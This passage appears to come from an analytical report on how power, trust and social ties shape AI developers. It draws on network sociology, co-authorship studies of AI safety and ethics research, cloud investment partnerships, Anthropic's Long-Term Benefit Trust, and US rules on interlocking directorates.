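A small calculation illustrates that logic. Iris works on safety at Northgate and trades private warnings about dangerous flaws with four people at other companies. Each round, she meets one of them at random. If she cheats by accepting a warning and withholding her own, she gains 2 once. That partner then never cooperates with her again, so she loses 2 each time they meet. After each round, another follows with probability *p*, so she can expect *p* / (1 − *p*) further rounds.

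If her partners never talk to one another, only the one she cheated will refuse, and she meets him in a quarter of the later rounds. Honesty pays when the expected cost of cheating is at least as large as the gain:

2 × ¼ × *p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ 2, which requires *p* ≥ 0.8

If they do talk, all four will refuse, and she pays in every later round:

2 × *p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ 2, which requires *p* ≥ 0.5

When *p* is 0.6, Iris can expect 1.5 more rounds. She gains 2 by cheating whether or not her partners talk, but she then loses 0.75 if they don't and 3 if they do. She is equally selfish in both cases, so shared information alone makes honesty the better choice when they talk.

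Talk among partners matters more when there are more of them. With twenty partners who do not talk, *p* would have to reach 0.95, because Iris would so rarely meet the one she had cheated. If they talk and everyone hears, the threshold stays at 0.5 however many partners there are. Even imperfect gossip can be enough. When *p* is 0.6, honesty is still her better choice if three of the four partners would refuse to deal with her after she cheated, but not if only two would.

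However, the example generously assumes that Iris's partners always discover her cheating. If they discovered it only half the time, her expected loss at *p* = 0.6 would fall from 3 to 1.5, and she would do better to cheat. It also assumes that they tell the truth about her, but a false rumour would punish her just as severely if she were honest. Finally, it assumes a small gain from cheating. If the gain were 20, as it might be for beating a rival to market, *p* would need to be about 0.91 to deter her, even with perfect gossip. Such trust is therefore weakest when a single decision is worth a great deal or when the person making it expects to leave the industry soon.

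### What uncertainty does to relationships

The calculation assigns Iris a partner at random, but real people can choose their partners, and their choices depend on how easily they can check what they are getting. Rice buyers can judge the grain on the spot, so they tend to shop around. Buyers of raw rubber cannot tell at the time of sale how carefully the grower produced it, so they tend to settle into long relationships with growers they trust.

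Kollock (1994), in *The Emergence of Exchange Structures*, recreated this difference in a laboratory. Participants played buyers and sellers who could trade with various partners over repeated rounds. In one market, buyers knew the quality of the goods before they paid. In the other, they learned it only afterwards, so sellers could lie about it. Participants who faced this uncertainty were more likely to commit to particular partners, trusted those partners more, and cared more about reputations. Because Kollock set the level of uncertainty himself, he could attribute these differences to it more confidently than an observer of real markets could.

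*Risk and Trust in Social Exchange* (Molm, Takahashi and Peterson, 2000) describes an experiment comparing people who negotiated the terms of each exchange with people who gave each other things and hoped for something in return. Trust and affection grew stronger among those without agreed terms, apparently because partners who were free to give nothing back could show goodwill by giving something. If a contract obliges Southgate to send Northgate its test results, Northgate learns little about Southgate's goodwill from receiving them. The contract may still be worthwhile, because Northgate may need the results more than it needs evidence of goodwill.

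The quality of safety testing, like that of rubber and unlike that of rice, is hard to judge at the time of sale. A report can look thorough even if the tests behind it were poor, and it may take months or a serious failure for anyone to notice. Developers are therefore likely to prefer evaluators whose people they already know. That may be sensible for each developer, but a better evaluator with no friends in the industry could wait a long time for its first contract. Kollock's participants were playing for modest stakes in a laboratory, so his experiment shows how people form attachments under uncertainty but is much weaker evidence about whether those attachments would survive a temptation worth billions.

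### Bonding and bridging ties

The political scientist Robert Putnam popularized these ideas in *Bowling Alone* (2000), a book about the decline of American clubs, churches and other associations. He distinguished bonding ties, which join people who are alike, from bridging ties, which join people across social divides. An ethnic fraternal lodge mostly creates bonding ties, whereas the civil rights movement created many bridging ones. Bonding ties are good for loyalty and help in hard times, while bridging ties are better for getting new information and contacts.

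Putnam saw the distinction between bonding and bridging ties as a matter of degree. He noted that a group can do both, as a church does when it brings together people of the same race but different social classes. He admitted that he had found no reliable national measure that separates the two.

Trust is hard to infer from a chart of AI companies, because ties between companies can still connect similar people. A monthly dinner for safety researchers from five rival developers is mostly bonding if all the guests went to similar universities and hold similar views about the future of AI, even though it looks like bridging because it crosses company lines. A tie between a developer's engineer and a trade unionist or a specialist in medical safety would cross a wider divide, even if the two spoke only twice a year.

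Ties across a divide also limit quarrels. Granovetter argued that people with friends on both sides have a strong reason to prevent a fight, so a dispute becomes a war only when people have split into two camps and too few have friends in both. A researcher with close friends at both Northgate and Southgate may do more to keep the two companies in a joint safety agreement than someone loyal to only one. Dense ties inside each company would not help much, and might give each side more people willing to fight.

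### When close ties do harm

Trust gives people opportunities to betray it. Granovetter noted that an embezzler must first persuade somebody to let him handle the accounts. Large frauds also need teams whose members trust one another, so the relationships that help honest people cooperate also help crooks. His main example was the owner of a diamond company who raised money on invoices for fake sales, with help from his accounting staff. When one of them began to cooperate with investigators, he had her and her assistant murdered, and the gunman also killed three television technicians who tried to help.

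Most collusion is more mundane. Granovetter quoted Adam Smith's complaint that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public". Coleman counted information-sharing that lets an industry fix prices as a form of social capital. He also noted that strong norms can stop people from trying new things, including things that would benefit everybody.

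Dense ties help a group enforce its norms, whatever they are. In a close-knit community, AI researchers will feel more pressure to report dangerous results if they expect that of one another, but more pressure to stay silent if they expect one another never to embarrass a colleague in public. We therefore can't infer much about safety from close ties between people at two companies unless we also know what those people expect of each other.

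The best evidence on when close ties stop helping comes from New York's clothing industry. Uzzi (1996), in *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, criticized embeddedness theory as too vague because its advocates said that social ties sometimes help exchange and sometimes derail it. He spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 firms. The interviewees distinguished between "one-shot deals", in which only money mattered, and close relationships with partners who were like family. Close partners trusted one another, solved problems together and shared details they kept from everyone else. One manufacturer told only his close contacts what was likely to sell next season. Another explained that a trusted partner who received flawed fabric might cut a short jacket instead of a long one, whereas a stranger would send the fabric back.

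This industry should have been a hard test for the theory. It was easy to enter and full of interchangeable firms, so dealing with strangers ought to have worked well. Trading partners also tended to come from different ethnic groups, typically Italian or Jewish manufacturers and Chinese contractors, so they could not rely on the sort of shared community that protected the diamond merchants.

Uzzi then used data on all the city's makers of "better dresses", a mid-priced class of clothing. Firms that belonged to networks of close partners were more likely to survive than those that dealt with everyone at arm's length, but only up to a threshold, beyond which further closeness made survival less likely. Uzzi (1997) explained in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* that a firm that relies too heavily on its close partners may be hit hard by an outside shock, such as losing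 a major partner, or may miss information from outside its circle. Well-run firms may also find it easier to attract loyal partners, so the ties may not account for all of the survival advantage.

A safety team that takes advice only from friends could fail in a similar way. Its members might all adopt the same test, miss the same flaw, and learn of it from an outsider months too late to act. The threshold for dressmakers does not indicate where the threshold for AI companies would be, and business survival is different from safety.

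The sociologist Alejandro Portes argued in a 1998 review that scholars had focused too much on the benefits of social capital. Strong ties within a group can keep outsiders from jobs and contracts, as they had in parts of New York's construction trade, where members of a few white ethnic groups had long controlled entry. Such groups also press their own members to conform. In a village, for example, shopkeepers who know a family well enough to give it credit also know how its teenagers behave.

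Portes's point about conformity probably matters most for AI safety. A researcher whose friends, partner and possible employers all belong to one circle knows a lot about the industry but also has a lot to lose by upsetting people in it. She may keep quiet even if nobody has threatened her, and her silence would look like agreement to outsiders.

### Trust that people can still check

Trust is useful because it saves people the trouble of checking, but it can go wrong for the same reason. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of AI developers and users, in which trusting a developer means checking on it less often. Each developer either pays extra to make its product safe or saves the money. Users can adopt a product blindly, avoid it, or check it at a cost, either every time or only occasionally once it has behaved well for a while. Developers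 and users gradually switch to the strategies that benefit them most.

A simple example using the model's payoffs shows why checking and penalties both matter. Suppose a developer earns 10 in each round that a user adopts its product, safety costs it 2 per round, and the game lasts ten rounds. If the user checks every time, a safe developer earns 8 a round, while an unsafe one earns 10 once and then loses the customer, averaging 1 a round. If the user never checks, the safe developer still earns 8 a round, but the unsafe one earns 10. A penalty of 3 per round would reduce that 10 to 7, making safety more profitable even if the user never checks.

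Users who encounter only safe products have no reason to keep paying for checks. As more of them stop checking, unsafe products become profitable again unless a penalty deters developers instead. Bashir and colleagues found that safe and widely used AI emerges when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the cost of safety and users can still afford to check at least occasionally.

The model's users are customers rather than fellow experts, and its regulator is only a fixed penalty. But the result carries over to the close circles that Coleman described. A diamond merchant who takes another's stones to examine in private still checks them. If Northgate's safety staff trust their friends at Southgate so completely that they never ask to see the test results, nobody will discover a broken promise or be able to spread word of it.

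### Where the two accounts differ

In *The Network Structure of Social Capital* (2000), Burt compared the evidence for his own theory, brokerage, with that for Coleman's, closure. He concluded that brokerage had more support, though circumstances mattered and the two could be combined. Much of the research he drew on concerned how well people and teams perform, so it does not settle which theory explains promises better. Granovetter (2005) also allowed for both embeddedness and the advantage of people who link separate networks. A company may well contain some of each, but the two accounts lead to different expectations about particular events.

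| Question | If ties work through power | If dense ties work through trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a tie? | Mostly the side that needs the other less, or a broker between groups that do not talk | Both sides, and often the people around them, who can rely on what they hear |
| What happens when safety conflicts with a funder's interest? | The developer gives way if it cannot replace the money, unless its critics control something it needs more | People keep promises to colleagues at some cost to themselves, and a funder in the same circle may accept a loss |
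| Does anyone punish a broken promise? | Only if the others can do without the offender, so the strongest company often escapes | Yes, if people find out and talk, and a well-connected offender has more relationships to lose |
| How do insiders treat outsiders? | They admit those who bring useful resources and exclude those who would weaken their own position | They are wary of strangers, however useful, until someone they trust vouches for them |

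Asking whether a dominant developer is punished for breaking a promise may be the best way to distinguish Emerson's theory from Coleman's. Emerson's theory implies that the developer can ignore its rivals' anger, but Coleman's implies that its leaders have old friends across the industry who will hear about the broken promise and think less of them. A researcher could look for a case in which a dominant company broke a promise, then check whether its leaders lost friends, staff or invitations, and whether they changed course as a result.

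The funder's case is harder to interpret. If a developer delays a release against its investor's wishes, its leaders may be keeping a promise, or they may fear losing essential engineers. A delay when jobs are scarce would be better evidence of trust, because the engineers would be less likely to leave.

The two accounts make several of the same predictions. Both imply that closely tied companies will develop similar norms, though this could also happen because like-minded people found one another. Both imply that a critic without friends or resources will struggle to be heard. Both also imply that a small developer will be punished if it breaks a promise while it needs its rivals' goodwill, whether by Emerson's coalition or by Coleman's closed circle. Favours fit either account too. Coleman treated them as credit slips that make a group more useful to all its members, but he also observed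 that members of the informal "Senate Club", who constantly traded such favours, were more powerful than other senators.

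## What co-authorship data show about AI safety research

Claims about power and trust depend on who is close to whom. Joint papers are the easiest ties to check because they list researchers' names and usually their employers. Two recent analyses of co-authorship seem to disagree. In one, researchers form two camps that seldom work together, while in the other, nearly all of them belong to a single connected network.

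### Safety and ethics as separate camps

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. Ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring decisions and loss of privacy. Many of them think worry about future catastrophe takes money and attention away from people AI is harming now, while some engineers find calls for "justice" too vague to build into a system.

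The two researchers started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". In a test on papers labelled by hand, the safety keywords wrongly matched 41 per cent of the unrelated papers, and the ethics keywords 56 per cent. The researchers therefore used a language model to judge each paper that matched, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. When they checked 120 of the model's decisions, one researcher agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

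Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the total number of keywords it matched. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 pure ethics papers (a score of 0) and 609 in between. They scored authors the same way, using all of each author's papers, and then dropped everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 people.

The study found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one field, safety or ethics. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. These percentages imply that, out of every 1,000 ties, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. If researchers had kept the same number of ties but ignored field when choosing co-authors, only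 about half the ties would have been within one field, so they strongly preferred co-authors from their own field.

The camps are less pure than the paper suggests, though. It describes these collaborations as being between people "exclusively focused" on one field, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, have mixed scores. A pure safety author has written only safety papers and a pure ethics author only ethics papers, so the two cannot have written one together. Every tie across the divide must therefore involve somebody mixed, and Roytburg and Miller must have placed at least some mixed authors in one camp or the other. (Being mixed may not mean much, since one mention of "transparency" in an abstract about hacking chatbots could be enough.)

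The scoring itself also produces some of the result. If two people have each written two papers, including one together, that joint paper is half the evidence for each person's label, which makes their labels more likely to match.

Roytburg and Miller compared their network with 1,000 random networks of each of two kinds. For the first kind, they kept all the ties and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. For the second, they kept each person's number of co-authors but randomly changed who those co-authors were. The real network was more divided than either kind, by more than chance would explain. But shuffling the labels also destroys the agreement between co-authors' labels that joint papers create, so this test can't show how much of the 83.1 per cent comes from the scoring.

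### How much depends on a few people

The paper's best-known claim is that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics. The results behind it are for authors rather than papers, and give the share of shortest paths between the two camps that pass through the authors with the most co-authors. Roytburg and Miller repeated the claim about papers, with the same results, in their 2026 conference version.

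| Network | Paths through the top 1% of authors | Paths through the top 5% | Paths through the top 5% after removing the 200 best-connected authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 58.0% | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| Labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% | 47.5% |
| Ties rewired | 38.3% | 77.0% | 18.3% |

With shuffled labels, the top 5 per cent still lie on 86.4 per cent of the paths, almost as many as with the real labels. People with dozens of co-authors lie on most paths between any two groups, so the figure is mainly evidence that AI research has hubs, and we can learn little from it about safety and ethics in particular.

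Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links are fragile, and their collaboration figures are the better evidence for this. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raises the share of ties within a camp from 83.1 to 85.8 per cent, removing 200 raises it to 89.7, and removing 400 raises it to 90.7. Ties across the divide therefore fall from about 17 per cent of the total to about 9, which means that the best-connected authors account for a disproportionate share of them. Roytburg and Miller also point out that the top authors' share of the paths falls sharply as the best-connected people are removed. This is weaker evidence, because the share falls faster in the rewired networks, and a falling share might only mean that the paths now run through other people.

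Safety researchers are more closely connected to one another than ethics researchers are. Within five steps, chains of co-authors connect 23.6 per cent of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9 per cent of pairs with one person from each camp, and 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers. If the labels were assigned at random, 21.5 per cent of the mixed pairs would be connected, so there is a real gap between the camps. But ethics researchers are connected to one another less often than to safety researchers, so ethics looks more like a set of small, scattered groups than a rival camp.

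The divide also appears in what the papers discuss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model score 3,555 papers on how far they engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. That figure includes papers that mention the other field only in passing; 25 per cent of ethics papers and 40 per cent of safety papers refer to it at least once. Open hostility appeared in only 32 papers, though ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side's framing outright. The scores are somewhat uncertain because the researchers' ratings matched the model's only moderately until they read its reasons and revised some of their own ratings.

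Ordinary specialisation probably explains most of this silence. Someone who studies how to hide a backdoor in a neural network has little reason to discuss unfair hiring. The silence does more harm where the two fields share a problem, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several, including models nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and the difficulty of teaching a system human values.

### A connected field of 200 papers

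In 2026, doctoral students in social science at Columbia University made a much smaller map, using 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting with landmark papers and adding others through online discussions, searches for prominent researchers and expert reading lists, such as Boaz Barak's syllabus at Harvard. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

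Each paper two people write together gives them a tie of strength 1/√(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of authors. Co-authors on a two-person paper get a tie of 1, and any two members of a team of 101 get 0.1. This reduces the effect of very large teams but does not remove it, because each of the 101 members has 100 such ties, which add up to 10. The students assumed that a collaboration is stronger when it has more points of contact, so they set the strength of a tie between two institutions at ln(1 + *ab*), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of authors from each. Ten authors split evenly between two institutions produce a tie of 3.3, while a split of nine and one produces 2.3.

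More than 95 per cent of the authors belong to one component, so a chain of joint papers connects any two of them. University and company researchers form separate clusters within it, connected by people with several affiliations. These people make up under 10 per cent of all authors but over 60 per cent of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness, the measure of how often someone lies on the shortest paths between others. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career rather than leaving for industry straight after a doctorate. Kasirzadeh has this kind of double affiliation, as the paper by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

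The two percentages can both be true if fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 authors score above the 75th percentile. Sixty per cent of a full quarter would be about 270 people, but 10 per cent of all authors is only about 180. The likely explanation is that most authors have only one paper in the set. Their co-authors are all linked to one another through that paper, so they lie between nobody and score zero. If more than three-quarters of authors score zero, the 75th percentile is also zero, and anyone with a higher score is above it.

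This weakens the finding, because an author needs at least two papers both to score above zero and to appear first under one employer and then under another. The students report that the pattern holds at every cut-off they tried. That helps a little, but prolific authors have more chances both to score highly and to change jobs. A better test would compare authors with several affiliations to equally prolific authors with only one.

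Elite universities were the most central institutions, on a measure that gives more weight to ties with well-connected partners. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any university but ranked much lower because they collaborated more internally. Overall, institutions showed almost no preference for partners of their own type. The students concluded that AI safety resembles a trading zone, where institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while remaining independent. The joint papers support the claim that institutions exchange knowledge, but they are not evidence about the rest of that conclusion.

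When the students asked for comments, one reader objected that 200 papers was too few. The fellowship programme MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and adding similar programmes might bring the total to 400 or 500. These programmes might also explain why universities looked so central, since they borrow mentors from elsewhere. The students agreed that fellows might list their graduate school even when a company researcher had supervised the work, and promised to check. They also planned to compare their results with a larger set of papers, though they worried that choosing papers by keyword would bias the sample.

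Another reader pointed out that the set reflected what a few communities consider canonical, and suggested following citations. About 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the papers in the set. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects the opinions of whoever picks it, and that citations are hard to interpret because people also cite work they think is wrong. They intended to publish corrected networks, so the existing figures are provisional.

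### Why both maps can be right

The two maps cover different research. Roytburg and Miller included both safety and ethics researchers and asked how the groups connect, while the Columbia students mapped a canon of safety work that leaves out most of the ethics papers. Safety researchers could be well connected to each other and still have few ties to ethics researchers.

A network can also be connected but divided. In the earlier example, Mara links two research groups of four. All nine people belong to one component, yet 12 of the 14 ties are within a group.

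The results also differ because the researchers collected papers in different ways. Searching for a prominent researcher's work turns up papers that share an author, so they are bound to be connected. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints partly to avoid this problem. But safety researchers often publish first as preprints or on forums. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) acknowledge this in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review that mostly excludes such work. They searched for AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group among the 383 they selected was about noise and outliers in data, an ordinary engineering topic that would be out of place in the students' canon.

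Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition, limited to making highly capable systems safe. In a set of 69,290 conference papers, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics, which had 1,213. Of the 2,182 safety papers in total, only 8 mention race in the title or abstract. Silva and Oduro admit that this is partly because their definition classifies most work on racial bias as ethics. A separate measure records the words that papers use for racial harm, whatever their category. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms, so the difference in language is real, though its exact size depends on the labels.

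Another count suggests that a canon can leave out much of the field. It covers 2,328 safety papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, about 600 of which had a confirmed connection to a known safety organisation or funder. The share with a confirmed connection fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of the 954 that the compilers could check for 2026. The compilers probably missed some connections, but the close-knit community still seems to be a shrinking part of a growing field. It may nevertheless include most of the people whom companies ask for advice.

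### How much of the research comes from industry

Industry's share of AI safety research depends on which institutions one counts and what one counts as a company paper, so no single figure is reliable. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found 383 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and 795 from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies therefore produced about a third of the papers, but only among eleven institutions that the researchers had picked. If citations are a guide, companies had more influence than their output suggests, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities.

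Of the 2,328 papers counted, 107 include Google DeepMind researchers, 74 include OpenAI researchers and 51 include Anthropic researchers, together at most about a tenth of the total. Google DeepMind led only 42 papers, fewer than the 48 led by MATS. Company researchers evidently often join or supervise work that other people lead, which fits the objection about fellowships.

*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that, in AI as a whole, academics and industry researchers write preprints together much less often than they would if co-authors were matched at random. A separate cluster of company authors is therefore not unique to safety research.

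### What this means for power and trust

The people with several affiliations are the best candidates for Burt's brokers, because they link clusters that are otherwise fairly separate. Author lists don't show whether anyone acts on what these people say. They can't be used to apply Dahl's test of power, which requires decisions on which people disagreed. They also don't reveal dependence in Emerson's sense, because a joint paper doesn't show which author could have managed without the other.

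The concentration of ties within safety research gives the trust account some support. Most of a safety researcher's co-authors work in the same field, so they may hear about it if she misleads a colleague. But closure requires that her contacts know one another, and joint papers exaggerate how often they do. Any three people on a paper form a closed triangle, and a team of 101 creates 5,050 ties, many between people who have barely spoken. People also write together because they already study the same things, so a cluster of like-minded authors could result from selection.

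Given the divide between safety and ethics researchers, a developer that offends only ethics researchers would upset few of the people its safety staff work with. The offence should therefore do it little harm, whether ties work through power or trust. Offending safety researchers should harm it more, through lost recruits if ties work through power and lost friends if they work through trust.

### What author lists leave out

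Co-authorship data miss some of the most useful ties, such as when a former colleague recommends someone for a job or warns an executive that a test was badly designed. They also miss many of the people who decide when to release a model, because those people do not publish research. According to Strauss and colleagues, companies increasingly keep research findings to themselves. A company that publishes less will look more isolated on co-authorship maps even if its staff talk to outsiders as much as before.

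Co-authorship data also still show old ties after the relationship has changed. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences connects Dario Amodei to co-authors at OpenAI and DeepMind, although he left OpenAI three years later and went on to compete with both companies.

Co-authorship data can also miss funding, because a grant may not appear in the list of authors. In the neighbouring field of social media research, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) counted the years in which each of 1,210 authors had received industry funding or collaborated with a company. The top 10 per cent of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Co-authorship data alone would have shown the collaborations but not the funding.

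## What investment, board and grant records show

Funding and board seats are better documented than conversations because companies sign contracts, regulators can demand to read them, and lawsuits can make private emails public. These records often show that someone had a chance to influence an AI developer, and sometimes how badly the developer needed them. They seldom show that the person used that chance or that it changed a safety decision.

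### What the cloud companies got for their money

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, ordered five companies to answer questions about their AI partnerships. Two were the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three were Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, which rent out computing power through their cloud services and had invested in the developers. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

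Dario Amodei said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the figure to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A developer with bills like that needs data centres as much as it needs cash. The partnerships supplied both, and in return the developers promised to spend much of the money with the investor who had provided it. These are the publicly reported amounts that FTC staff collected:

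| Partnership | Investment | Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise attached to the latest $4 billion of investment |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Staff call this circular spending. Anthropic promised Google at least $450 million more than Google had invested. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams chose the investment and negotiated the cloud contract. But internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw investments and cloud contracts as linked, and one listed the chance of a large cloud contract first among its reasons for the partnership.

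The documents are unusually good evidence about dependence, in Emerson's sense of how much each side needs the other. One cloud company reasoned that it was risking little by building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. That suggests the supplier could manage without the developer. But suppliers also wanted things that few other customers could offer. One hoped to stop a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips, and another described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for seeing what equipment AI would need. Each side therefore had some power over the other, but the documents don't show who would have won a serious disagreement.

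The partnerships' terms went beyond spending commitments. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. One cloud company also had a right to give input on a subject the FTC blacked out before publication. That right would matter a great deal for safety if it covered when to release new models, but the subject could also be something unrelated to safety, such as logo placement.

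Some terms restricted the developer's dealings with others. OpenAI used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider from 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. At least one partnership had what lawyers call a parity clause, which effectively barred the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud, or from keeping a substantially better version for its own customers.

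A parity clause has a commercial purpose, but it could also hinder a cautious release. Suppose Northgate wants to offer a new model to 200 customers of its own service and watch for misuse for a month. Under a strict parity clause, it would also have to offer the model on its supplier's cloud, where it may see much less of how customers use it. It might then decide to launch everywhere at once. FTC staff did not report that this had happened, and real contracts may well allow small trials.

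One investor also looked at weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, source code or training methods, sometimes with a right to sell products based on it. If that access lets the cloud company continue without the developer, it has more leverage in a disagreement. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

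In at least one partnership, employees of one company could spend most of their time working in the other's teams. One respondent called such people "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. An engineer who spends a year in another company's office could pick up its testing habits as easily as its methods for making models run faster, and this tie would not show up in a search of joint papers.

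But the FTC was studying competition, and its staff didn't connect any of these rights to a decision to delay or hurry a release. They noted that the companies had exercised their rights to varying degrees. The staff also removed or disguised confidential details and relied on documents from no later than September 2024, so some of the terms may have changed. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson valued the description of the partnerships but dissented from the final part, on their possible effects, because he considered it speculation, and drawing conclusions about safety from these contracts would require more speculation than the staff engaged in.

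### Who owns the developers now

The ownership of both developers has changed since the FTC's study. Amazon and Google will each own more than 5 per cent of Anthropic when it lists its shares. A partner without ordinary voting rights could still decline to invest again or demand tougher terms for computing power.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved its plans. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation now has a 26 per cent stake in the business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. The foundation is worth roughly $130 billion, much of it on paper as its stake in the company. It has started giving grants, including a round of $40.5 million, which the head of a Californian foundation called embarrassingly small.

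The foundation owns little except shares in OpenAI, so it will have more to give away if the company grows. Its directors may sincerely want OpenAI to be careful, but a long delay to a profitable model would cost the foundation money, as it would any other shareholder. We can therefore infer something about the foundation's incentives from the size of its stake, but very little about how it would vote.

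### A trust meant to limit investors

Anthropic tried to deal with this problem by giving some power over its board to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five members that can select and remove some of the company's directors, with that number set to grow over time to a majority. Stockholders elect the rest. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors balance profit against a stated public purpose.

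Suppose Anthropic's directors want to delay a model by six months, which would cost shareholders several billion dollars. Angry shareholders could replace the board at an ordinary company, but at Anthropic they could replace only the directors they had elected. The other directors would answer to the Trust's five members, who lose nothing from the delay. The Trust only has to choose directors who would consider a delay and leave them in their seats afterwards; it does not have to approve the delay itself.

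The Trust has now used its power to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, as the company announced when Vas Narasimhan joined. The company's announcements don't show whether the Trust turned down other candidates, or whether its directors have ever outvoted the rest on a question of safety. Even without such a vote, the Trust may be influencing decisions, because investors may avoid fights they expect to lose. Or everyone on the board may agree, and the Trust may have made no difference so far. To tell which is true, we would need a case in which the Trust's directors and the investors wanted different things.

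The Trust also does not reduce Anthropic's need for computing power. Directors who own no shares in the company must still consider who will supply next year's chips, and two likely suppliers, Amazon and Google, are investors. If either objected to a safety measure and withdrew its data centres, the Trust could protect the directors' jobs but not replace the lost computing power.

Its members do at least come from outside the AI industry. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was joining. According to Anthropic, another member, Richard Fontaine, runs the Center for a New American Security and has worked at the State Department and the National Security Council. In Putnam's terms these are bridging ties, and people who owe nothing to the AI safety community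 may be more willing to ask it awkward questions.

Still, these people have moved between government and policy institutes and now help to oversee a large company, a pattern Mills would have recognized. Chris Liddell, whom Anthropic named to its board, is also a director of the Council on Foreign Relations. These ties don't mean that any of these people would defer to investors. But we cannot learn what a trustee's friends think from a rule about financial interests, and friends may matter more than shares when a trustee judges whether a delay would be reasonable.

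### The ban on shared directors

American law treats some board ties as dangerous in themselves. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars anyone, with some exceptions, from being a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time, an arrangement called an interlocking directorate. The "business scan" that Useem described can be dangerous between competitors. Congress worried that rivals with a shared director would swap commercial secrets or coordinate their plans.

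A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone did either of these things, because the ban is meant "to nip in the bud incipient antitrust violations", in the words of a court decision that the agencies quote. The ban targets the opportunity to do them, which is also what a chart of board seats shows.

The exceptions are quite large. Under the thresholds in force in early 2025, each company had to have more than $48,559,000 in capital, surplus and undivided profits. The ban also did not apply in any of these cases:

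- Either company's competing sales were below $4,855,900.
- Either company's competing sales were below 2 per cent of its total sales.
- Both companies' competing sales were below 4 per cent of their total sales.

A hypothetical company, Northgate, sells $2 billion of AI models a year and nothing else. A software company with total sales of $200 billion sells $3 billion of rival models. Its AI business is larger than all of Northgate but makes up only 1.5 per cent of its sales, so the same person could legally sit on both boards. A diversified company may therefore escape the ban while its AI business is young, which could be when it and its rival are deciding how carefully to test their models.

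The best-known case in AI involves Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017. He joined OpenAI's board in March 2018 according to a federal court, or in March 2017 according to the government's summary of a legal complaint, and left it in March 2023. On either date, he sat on both boards when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. He could have told each company a good deal about the other, but board lists do not show whether he did, or whether he left the room when the other company was discussed.

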